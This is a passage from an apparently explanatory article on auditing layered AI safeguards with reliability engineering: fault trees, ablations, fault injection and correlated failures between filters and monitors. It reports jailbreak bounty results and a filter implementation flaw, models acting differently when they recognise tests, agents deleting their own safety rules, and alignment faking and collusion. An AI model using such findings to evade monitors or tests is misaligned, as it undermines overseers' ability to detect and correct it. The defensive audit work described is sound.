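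The ranking changes as the audit proceeds. If the auditor tries to fetch 20 other customers' records and the store blocks every attempt, the doubt about the rule might fall to 0.1%. Its load multiplied by doubt would then be 0.001, and the filter would move to the top. Laitonen and Niemelä make a related point about nuclear plants in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*. Operators prioritize a critical component to make it more reliable, but changing its reliability also changes the importance measures. Laitonen and Niemelä suggest reading the measures in pairs, such as Birnbaum importance and the probability of failure.

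A serious doubt about one component can also hide the importance of others. Including the 10% doubt in q_S lowers the RAW of the model from 8.5 to 1.4 and that of the filter from 17 to 1.8. Both fall below NEI's threshold of 2 only because the risk they are compared with has become so large. NEI calls this masking. Where one pessimistic estimate dominates the total, its guideline has analysts calculate the measures with and without the dominant contributor and keep any component that qualifies either time. Without the access rule, the RAW is 10 for the model and 20 for the filter, so both qualify.

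### Failure probabilities that nobody knows

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how often an AI component fails. Unlike a pump, a language model may fail more often because somebody wants it to. The figure q_M = 0.1 might be right for customers who are just curious but badly wrong for one who has found a clever way to phrase a request so that the model fails.

Suppose an attacker finds wording that makes the model reveal notes 90% of the time, in a form that the filter misses 80% of the time. The total risk rises to 0.72. The access rule's RAW falls from 167 to 1.4 and its Fussell–Vesely importance falls to 0.0014. Both are now below their thresholds, even though the rule hasn't changed and its failure would still expose every customer's records.

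*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify and specify most failure modes in advance, which limits how directly they can apply it to AI. An attack that nobody has imagined is missing from the tree, so better estimates for the listed events won't account for it. The paper still presents the approach as worth adapting, and describes a framework for finding hazards by systematically examining an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. This may well uncover more hazards, but an auditor can't use it to determine when the list is complete.

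Traditional engineers have also ranked components using very uncertain failure rates. In the Space Shuttle data that Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce, the entry for a burst disk, a part meant to rupture under pressure, lists no recorded failures and gives a failure rate whose upper bound is 225 times its lower bound. Engineers used numbers like this because going without quantitative analysis was also risky. An early calculation in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the result discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

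Stamatelatos and colleagues also report that fewer than 20% of the basic events in many past fault trees accounted for more than 90% of the risk. The events' importances tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so imprecise data usually had little effect on the ranking. Whether this holds for AI systems is an open question, but there are three ways to rank components without precise probabilities.

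The auditor can rank components by structure alone, using the size of the smallest cut set that contains each one. This puts the access rule first, with the model and the filter tied for second. An attacker who makes the model less reliable doesn't change this order. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that some plants had already replaced importance measures with a method based on success paths, the combinations of working components that are enough to prevent the accident. The support assistant has two success paths, and both include the access rule, one with the model and the other with the filter.

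This is a good way to start, and it takes very little time once the tree exists. But it gives the login service the same rank as the untested access rule, and a real system may have dozens of single points of failure. More seriously, the cut sets won't include any attack that was left out of the tree.

The auditor can replace each probability with a low and a high value and check whether the ranking changes. NEI does this for human errors and common-cause failures, using the 5th and 95th percentiles of each estimate. In the support assistant, the access rule has the highest Birnbaum importance over most of the possible range. If the model and the filter fail equally often, the access rule stays first until they both fail about 62% of the time. The order of the model and the filter is much less certain, because the filter ranks higher only if the model fails more often. If the ranges for their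 failure probabilities overlap, the auditor can't tell which matters more and should probably treat them as equal.

Ranges work less well when somebody is attacking the system. NEI can rely on experience showing that the high values in nuclear risk assessments are usually not far above the average, but the attack above multiplied the model's failure rate by nine and the filter's by 16. An attacker also looks for the worst value in the range, so for hostile customers the auditor should use the high end rather than the average.

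Stamatelatos and colleagues describe how analysts who lack good data on human error first use a deliberately high error rate, then estimate the rate more carefully only if the total risk changes. The auditor can go further and calculate how bad each component would have to be for the company to act differently.

Suppose the company will launch the assistant only if the probability of a disclosure in these conversations is below 1%. If the other two values are right, the total stays below the limit as long as

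- the model reveals notes less than 18% of the time;
- the filter misses fewer than 9% of them;
- the access rule fails less than 0.5% of the time.

The auditor now only has to know whether each failure rate is above or below these thresholds. If the model reveals notes in ten of 100 test conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 5% to 18%, which is just good enough. If the filter misses five of 100, the interval is about 2% to 11%, so the company needs to test the filter on more cases before it can decide. For the access rule, even a 0.5% chance that the rule is completely wrong would push the total over the limit.

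This seems the best of the three because it connects the ranking to something the company will do, but it requires the company to state a limit, which many organisations would rather not do. The values also interact, so the auditor has to check plausible combinations too. If the model and the filter are both slightly better than their own limits, at 17% and 8%, the total is about 1.5%.

The calculation can show that a decision shouldn't depend on certain components. If an attacker can make the model reveal notes 90% of the time, the filter would have to miss fewer than 1% of them, whatever form they came in. The company probably can't demonstrate that, so it would do better to stop giving the model the notes about fraud and refund limits. Then neither component would have to protect them. The company would still depend on the access rule, which the auditor can begin to test in a few minutes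 by logging in as one customer and asking for another's invoice.

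## Testing a component by removing it or making it fail

An auditor can test a component in three ways. In an ablation, the auditor removes or disables the component and measures how much worse the system gets. In fault injection, the component stays in place but returns errors, stale data or nothing, and the auditor observes how the rest of the system responds. In probing a guarantee, the auditor tries to do something that should be impossible, such as opening one customer's invoice while logged in as another.

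### Choosing a test

A probe is the best test of a claim that something can never happen, because a single success refutes the claim. Apparently nobody ran such a probe on the boundary in the 2026 hacking exercises. A blocked attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one because it covers only one path on one day, so the auditor should also try every other route on the map, such as the server that supplies software updates.

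Ablation suits claims about how much a safeguard contributes, such as "the filter stops most of the leaks". It can also reveal a dependency missing from the map. In *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), researchers removed modules one at a time from a system that protects autonomous agents. Each removal raised the success rate of the attack it was expected to affect by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. Removing one module, the governor, also unexpectedly raised the success rate of another attack from 0% to 97%, because a second module depended on it.

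Fault injection suits a component that the system can't run without. If the auditor removed the support assistant's login service, the assistant would send no replies and the auditor would have nothing to measure. Fault injection also suits a component that may fail only partly. If nobody knows whether the filter fails open, the auditor can make it take ten seconds to answer and see whether the assistant sends the reply anyway.

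An auditor can't always test a component by removing it. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a system with switches for turning off individual safety layers, such as permission filtering and validation, so that testers can measure what each one contributes. The layer that limits which records the system can reach has no switch, because the database enforces it. An auditor would have to probe that layer instead. It is mildly reassuring that nobody can switch it off by accident.

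### Safe conditions

Removing a safeguard can cause the harm it normally prevents, so the auditor should agree with the company beforehand on where the test runs, how much it can affect and when it stops. The test could run on a staging copy, which is a separate copy of the system for testing.

| Test | Where it runs | Scope | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A staging copy with invented customers and notes | One safeguard, or one chosen group, for test accounts only | Stop if any output leaves the copy, and restore the safeguard automatically after an hour |
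| Fault injection | A staging copy whose tools change only test records | One tool and one kind of fault | End each run after a fixed time or number of steps |
| Boundary probe | The real boundary, because a copy may have different settings | One request containing no data, to a server the company owns | Stop and report at the first connection |

An auditor who plans to switch off a model's safeguards should probe the test network first, because the network's isolation will provide most of the protection once the safeguards are off.

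A staging copy can also have unnoticed connections to live systems. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that records the responses an agent gets from its tools, then replays them with one response altered. But once the agent departs from its original sequence of calls, its later calls go to the live tools. An agent that reacts unexpectedly to an error could therefore change real records.

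In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) give good examples of limits and controls. Their software sits between an agent and its tools, and the software's settings determine which calls it can affect. They ended each run after 3,000 seconds or a fixed number of rounds. They also ran every task with the software passing everything through unchanged, to check that it wasn't causing failures by itself.

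### Anthropic's classifiers, on and off

Anthropic has published results with and without the filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two of them, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Both are language models that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples written from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. They target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The output filter rescores the answer at every token, so it can stop an answer partway.

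Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports described a method that worked on all ten, despite an estimated 3,000 hours or more of work. But the filters also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made the product almost unusable.

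Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the attackers' prompts with different safeguards in place. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. Because they added the layers in only one order, these figures don't show how much the output filter would stop by itself.

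A later version used smaller models and a constitution about chemical weapons. On 5,681 attempts of kinds absent from the filters' training data, the success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to less than 5% with the filters. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The success rate without filters was 14% in one test and 86% in the other, although both models had safety training. The models differed, but the choice of prompts probably explains most of the gap. The prompts in the first test came from people trying to get past the filters, and many had drifted from the original questions. For the second test, Anthropic kept only prompts that worked on a model without safeguards. A filter's measured contribution therefore depends heavily on the test set, and an auditor should ask where the prompts came from before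 comparing two such figures.

The attackers also found an implementation error that no measurement of the filters' accuracy would have revealed. It let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer, which made one report appear to contain a method that worked on every question. An engineer could have found the error by setting the filter to flag a harmless test phrase, asking the model to repeat the phrase in the middle of a long answer, and checking whether anything arrived after it.

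Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but used more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive first stage in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a small detector that reads numbers the guarded model has already computed, which adds almost no compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

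| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to believe. The evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. Even if the final version and the original pair were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in the final version's share of the queries. The attackers also faced different questions and rewards in some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked against the two-stage system on every question, though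 they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a filter processes real traffic but its verdicts don't affect the replies. This method can safely show what a new safeguard would block, but not what would happen if an existing one were removed.

### Agents with faulty tools

The support assistant depends on search results and customer records, which can be wrong without an error message. Recent experiments suggest that AI agents handle bad data much worse than outright failures. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool timed out, returned an error, refused permission or changed its format, but only about 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Asked for India's current population,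 three of the five presented the 2011 census figure as current, even though the tool's response included the year.

Retrying raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but no remedy raised its score on stale data above about four in ten. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and regard these results as a hypothesis. None of the five agents used a recent frontier model, so the percentages may be out of date.

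Iannillo and colleagues based the faults they introduced on problems reported in 1,774 public software projects. Most were permanent, and 71% were explicit errors. With the faults active, the average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs. A company that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger of the two models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one.

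The layout of a system may matter more than the model it uses. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted messages between cooperating agents in more than 29,000 runs. A flat arrangement succeeded 53% of the time, against about 3% for a chain or a hierarchy. This was mainly because the agent making the decision could often get the missing evidence by another route. Among failures with complete records, about a fifth gave no immediate sign of trouble, and that share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing.

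Agent design may also matter. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while one that reviewed its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). These samples are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Fault-injection results are also easy to misread. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, about 12% of the runs with faults switched on never encountered one, in some cases because the agent answered without calling any tool. Leaving out those runs increases the drop in the score from 60% to 67%. The auditor should therefore confirm from the logs that each fault occurred.

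The timing of the evidence matters as well. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made an airline's booking tool report success without changing the reservation, which an agent could discover only by reading the reservation again. Across all the faults tested, agents relied on false information in 44 runs where they also saw evidence against it at some point. In 27 of these, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the information. In the other 17, the agent had the evidence in time and still went wrong. Forcing the support assistant to re-read an order before confirming its cancellation would help when the evidence would otherwise come too late, but it might not help an agent that goes wrong despite having the evidence.

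### Removing one part at a time

Suppose a system has two safeguard layers, A and B. Harm occurs in 1% of trials with both on, 2% with either one off and 40% with both off. If an auditor removes A, puts it back and then removes B, each removal raises the harm rate by one percentage point, so both layers look almost useless. Removing both at once raises it by 39 points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a fairer account. The auditor starts with every layer off, adds them one at a time and records how much harm each one removes when it joins. The Shapley value is a layer's average over all possible orders. If A comes first, it cuts harm from 40% to 2%, or 38 points. If it comes second, it cuts harm from 2% to 1%, or one point. Its average is

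(38 + 1) / 2 = 19.5 points

and B's is the same, so the two credits add up to the full 39.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent then changes nothing, so each gets zero credit. *SkillShapley* (2026) scored blocks of an agent's written instructions on three tasks. Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those that ranked highest in one-at-a-time tests.

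*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows how one-at-a-time tests can gradually make a system less safe. Liu and Long studied agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it passes a test. One agent's notes held login credentials belonging to several people, and four written rules told it not to use the wrong ones. They measured harm for all 16 combinations of the rules and found that either of two rules was enough to keep harm at or below 5%. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6% of trials, compared with 42% for deletions that didn't.

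A test that accepted any change that helped the agent solve more tasks was unlikely to reject the early deletions. In five of six runs the agent ended up unprotected, and in four it had no rules left. Another test, which also checked for harm, still let three deletions through. With the resulting instructions, the original model caused harm in 2.5% of trials, but a weaker model misused credentials in 57.5%.

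So and colleagues propose accepting a change only if the system would stay safe after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. An auditor can use the same rule. In the two-layer example, it would prohibit deleting A, because the system would then depend entirely on B.

Calculating Shapley values requires testing every combination, which is four settings for two layers but 1,024 for ten. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of their mathematical guarantees can fail when a model gives different answers to the same input, so the auditor needs to test each combination repeatedly. Because a Shapley value is an average, it can also hide that a component helps in one setting and does damage in another. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components for performance, not safety. Adding self-reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score on one model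 and raised it on a larger one, although the result for the larger model came from a single run.

The effect of removing part of a safeguard can depend on the model. *SafeRedirect* (2026) tested a protective prompt on several models. Removing one element of the prompt raised the failure rate from 4.0% to 81.7% on Grok 4.1 Fast but left it almost unchanged on Kimi K2.5, at 2.7% against 3.0%. An ablation result therefore applies to the model tested, and the company should repeat the test when the model changes.

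For most decisions, the measured harm for each combination is more useful than the average. When A is switched off, the system loses one point if B is working and 38 if B has already failed, so the average of 19.5 describes neither case. When there are too many combinations to test, the minimal cut sets show which ones matter most. The support assistant has a cut set containing the model and the filter, so the auditor should test what happens when both fail. The auditor can simulate the model's failure by sending drafts that contain invented staff notes to the filter, as if the model had revealed them.

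Language models can also compensate for a disabled part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer, a stage of a model's internal computation, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so gives the rest a reason to learn to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied the same effect, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. An organisation may behave the same way. If human reviewers know that the filter is off, they will probably read more carefully, making the filter look less important than it is.

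### How many clean trials are enough

If the auditor runs *n* independent trials and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean trials support a claim of "below 1%" with 95% confidence, and "below 0.1%" takes 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

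If 20 attempts to fetch other customers' records are all blocked, the access rule almost certainly works at least some of the time. But a rule that fails 5% of the time would still block all 20 attempts about 36% of the time. The support company could tolerate a failure rate of up to 0.5%, so it needs 600 attempts with no failures, which a script could run quickly.

Comparing two settings takes far more trials when the difference is small. In the two-layer example, the auditor would need about 1,800 trials with A on and another 1,800 with A off to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2%. With both layers off, ten trials would produce about four harmful results. Removing both layers therefore takes far fewer trials and is more informative.

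The 3/*n* bound depends on the trials being independent. If the auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would only show that the failure rate is probably below 10%. The bound is also weaker if failures go unnoticed. If the person or model marking the answers catches only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials support a failure rate below 2%.

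The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Three hundred polite questions in English are poor evidence of how the system will handle an angry customer writing in Polish, and worse evidence of how it will handle an attacker, who will keep trying until something works. The auditor needs different trials rather than more of the same, preferably written by people trying to make the system fail.

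A model is harder to test if it can recognise tests. In the hacking exercises, Anthropic's models behaved differently depending on how real the environment looked. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only 150 of the 300 trials are then informative, and the bound doubles to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the auditor learns nothing about how it behaves in real use, however many trials they run. The model is less likely to recognise a test made from real conversations with the names changed, but the auditor usually can't tell how often it still does.

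## Checking whether safeguards fail together

Most of the support assistant's estimated 0.6% risk of disclosure is the chance that the model and the filter both fail, calculated by multiplying their failure rates (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%). This calculation is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that the filter is no more likely to fail when the model has failed. With the same failure rates, both would fail in 5% of conversations if the filter failed only when the model did. That is ten times the 0.5% estimate and well above the company's 1% limit.

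Independence is a load-bearing assumption in any safety claim that multiplies failure rates, and it matters more as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together, which means nine of them add no protection.

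### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to allow for common-cause failures, such as that of Ariane 5's two inertial reference units, is the beta-factor model. Suppose two similar layers each fail with probability *q*, and a fraction *β* of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables both. Then

joint failure ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 we would expect if the failures were independent.

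Almost all of the total comes from the first term, so adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. A third layer would reduce the second term to less than a millionth but leave the total at about 0.0010. Halving *β* would nearly halve the total.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, calls this the most basic model, because it assumes that the shared cause always disables every component in the group. That assumption is too pessimistic for a vendor update that weakens the AI model a lot and the filter only slightly. It is also hard to choose a value for *β*. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components by similarities such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Analysts can estimate how often such groups fail together from decades of plant records, but a company with a new filter has no such records.

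### Inputs that are hard for every layer

Two layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some inputs are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for systems in which several programmers write the same program separately. For each input *x*, they defined *θ*(*x*) as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it, which is in effect the input's difficulty. If two versions come from programmers chosen at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

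joint failure = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The second step is the definition of variance. A variance can't be negative, so even if the programmers never communicate, the joint failure rate is never lower than the rate independence would predict. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose two layers each fail on half of the hardest tenth of inputs and never otherwise. Each fails 5% of the time overall, so if they were independent, both would fail together 0.25% of the time. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs. The formula gives the same answer, with a squared mean of 0.0025 plus a variance of 0.0225. An attacker who can tell which inputs are hard will send only those and get past both layers 25% of the time.

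Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding versions doesn't always help when the majority decides. The same problem can affect a panel of language models used as judges. If each judge is wrong 80% of the time on a certain kind of question, a panel of three is wrong about 90% of the time. Adding filters doesn't cause this problem when any one of them can block a reply.

The result assumes that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended it to versions developed by different methods and showed that this diversity reduces simultaneous failures. The same input may be harder for one method than for another, so the covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance. If one filter struggles with long messages and the other with messages in Polish, they may fail together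 even less often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a program they trusted.

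Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and the paper's statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same inputs. If those two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

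The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these faults.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose this kind of programming, objected, as did three of his former students. They argued that the development process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the programs were too small, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments.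 They conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually difficult. The critics also reported few identical faults in a later set of programs. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the critics had not tested whether the failures were independent.

The best answer to the critics is a replication by a NASA team, which studied 20 programs from four universities. The team used a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part. Knight and Leveson report that it reached the same conclusion. The project's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that the value of redundancy depends on how independent the failures caused by design faults are.

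The experiment is still limited by its small programs and student programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. They also did not claim that redundancy is useless. Letting three programs vote reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about 17-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to roughly 0.000001. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that such systems can be worth having even if their failures aren't independent.

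### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, which is a good reason to expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set of questions and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

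Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

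The random baseline probably exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both give the right answer will also appear to share an error. The more important limitation for an auditor is that the measure covers only questions both models got wrong, so it can't show whether they were wrong on the same questions unusually often. A filter can miss a disclosure only by letting it through, so the relevant measure is how often both layers miss the same disclosure.

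Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a more suitable measure, which subtracts the agreement that two models' accuracies would produce by chance. For yes-or-no decisions it reduces to

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two filters are each right 90% of the time. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of inputs. If both are wrong on 7% of inputs, each is wrong alone on another 3%, so they agree on 94%. The score is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement.

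Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. But the study only covers multiple-choice questions, and, like the study by Kim and colleagues, it used models that are now old.

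Shared errors also affect tests in which one model marks another, as in GOV.UK Chat's evaluations. If both models have learned the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues tried nine judges on 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as judge, rated a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%. Goel and colleagues couldn't establish that the similarity caused the higher marks.

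*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks on one open model, including a safety classifier, two filters that check the text and two detectors that read the model's internal state. The correlation between two defences' failures, *φ*, is 0 if they fail independently. It was positive in all 15 measurable pairs, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. If two defences each fail on 10% of attacks, correlations in this range mean that both fail on 3.7% to 7.8% of attacks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

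Almost all of the correlation disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty. This is what Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict, and it suggests that the layers failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for all of them. That doesn't make the layers any safer, because attackers can choose the hard attacks.

Overlap is harder to measure when a safeguard works well. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports that one safety classifier blocked 96% of attacks, which left so few failures that its correlation with every other layer was close to zero. An auditor could easily mistake the low correlation for independence. The study calls measuring effective safeguards an open problem.

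*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) compared 12 language-model monitors in 66 pairs to find what predicts whether an attack will fool both monitors in a pair. Relying on the same source of information was a strong predictor (rank correlation 0.75). Failing together on ordinary items was a weak predictor (0.14), and belonging to the same model family was not a strong one (−0.10). This is one study, and it conflicts somewhat with the finding that models from the same company share errors, perhaps because an attacker who plants false information affects everything that reads it. If the result holds up, switching to another vendor's filter may achieve little when both filters read the same forged record, and tests on everyday inputs would be a poor guide to whether monitors will fail together under attack.

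### Failure modes of alignment techniques

Some safeguards are part of the model's training, and a developer may present several alignment techniques as several layers of defence. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three techniques fit easily into current training methods: learning from people's ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These have five of the seven failure modes in common. All three could fail if

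- AI capabilities advance suddenly or far beyond the supervisor's;
- the model starts pretending to be aligned early in training;
- training on a narrow bad example, such as insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- the model applies what it learned in training badly in new situations.

Two other techniques share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, but the two might collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so collusion is irrelevant, but a deceptive model might trick it. Dung and Mai consider the combination promising, although both techniques depend on how the model behaves in new situations.

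These are the judgments of two researchers, who describe their analysis as exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its summary table, for example, marks deception and collusion as no problem for iterated amplification, in which people divide tasks among weaker AIs to train a stronger one, but the text says that the AIs may be prone to both. If two techniques share a failure mode, one condition could defeat both, but they won't necessarily fail at the same time. Still, an operator shouldn't count a vendor's use of both human and AI ratings as two independent layers. Dung and Mai left out safeguards such as monitoring, but regard them as promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques they analyzed.

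### Measuring the overlap

An auditor can begin by listing everything that two layers share. For the support assistant's model and filter, the list might look like this.

| Shared | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The vendor's servers run both | Make both return faulty output in a staging copy |
| Base model | The filter is the same model with different instructions | Try every attack that beats one on the other |
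| Training data | Both learned mostly from English text | Repeat the tests in Polish |
| Information | Both recognise staff notes by a label | Remove the label from an invented note |
| Credentials | One account can edit the system prompt and switch off the filter | Try both changes in a staging copy |
| Configuration | One file holds the system prompt and the filter's threshold | Load a file that contains an error |
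| Staff | One engineer wrote both prompts and marks the tests | Ask someone else to mark a sample |

The list should also include outside testers, since several AI developers had used Irregular's environments. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on language models that check each other's work, adds shared prompt templates and document collections. It treats the correlation between similar checkers as potentially high unless test data justify a lower figure, which is a sensible default for auditors too.

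The next step is to measure both layers on the same inputs. Testing the filter on drafts with invented staff notes, as in an ablation, shows how well it catches disclosures in general, but the filter may do worse on drafts in which the model actually reveals notes. Suppose the auditor sends the assistant 1,000 attack prompts, the model reveals notes in 100 of its drafts, and the filter misses 20 of those. Both layers then fail on 2% of prompts, not 0.5%. To stay within the company's limit, the filter would have to miss fewer than 9% of the model's failures. It missed 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%, so the company shouldn't launch.

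*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI models that write and check software, recommends reporting the overlap separately for each kind of fault. For example, a checker may be independent of the code-writing model on memory errors but share its mistakes about who is allowed to do what. The paper also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either side's model, vendor or fine-tuning changes.

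This method needs many failures. If the model revealed notes in only one of every 1,000 drafts, the auditor would need about 100,000 prompts to collect 100 failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two layers fail together less than once in a million trials would take three million trials without a joint failure.

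If the overlap is too high, the company can make the layers more different, or it can stop claiming that they are independent and use the measured 20% in the calculation instead of 5%. If the company has no measurement, it should assume the worst case, in which both layers fail together whenever the more reliable one fails.

### The costs of diversity

Cost used to be the main obstacle to building diverse versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that *N* independent versions cost about *N* times as much as one, although language models have made writing them much cheaper. Someone still has to test, run and update each version.

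A second vendor also adds a dependency that is a single point of failure in the fault tree. Its filter would have to read drafts containing staff notes to check for them, so a leak at that vendor would disclose the notes even if the other layers worked.

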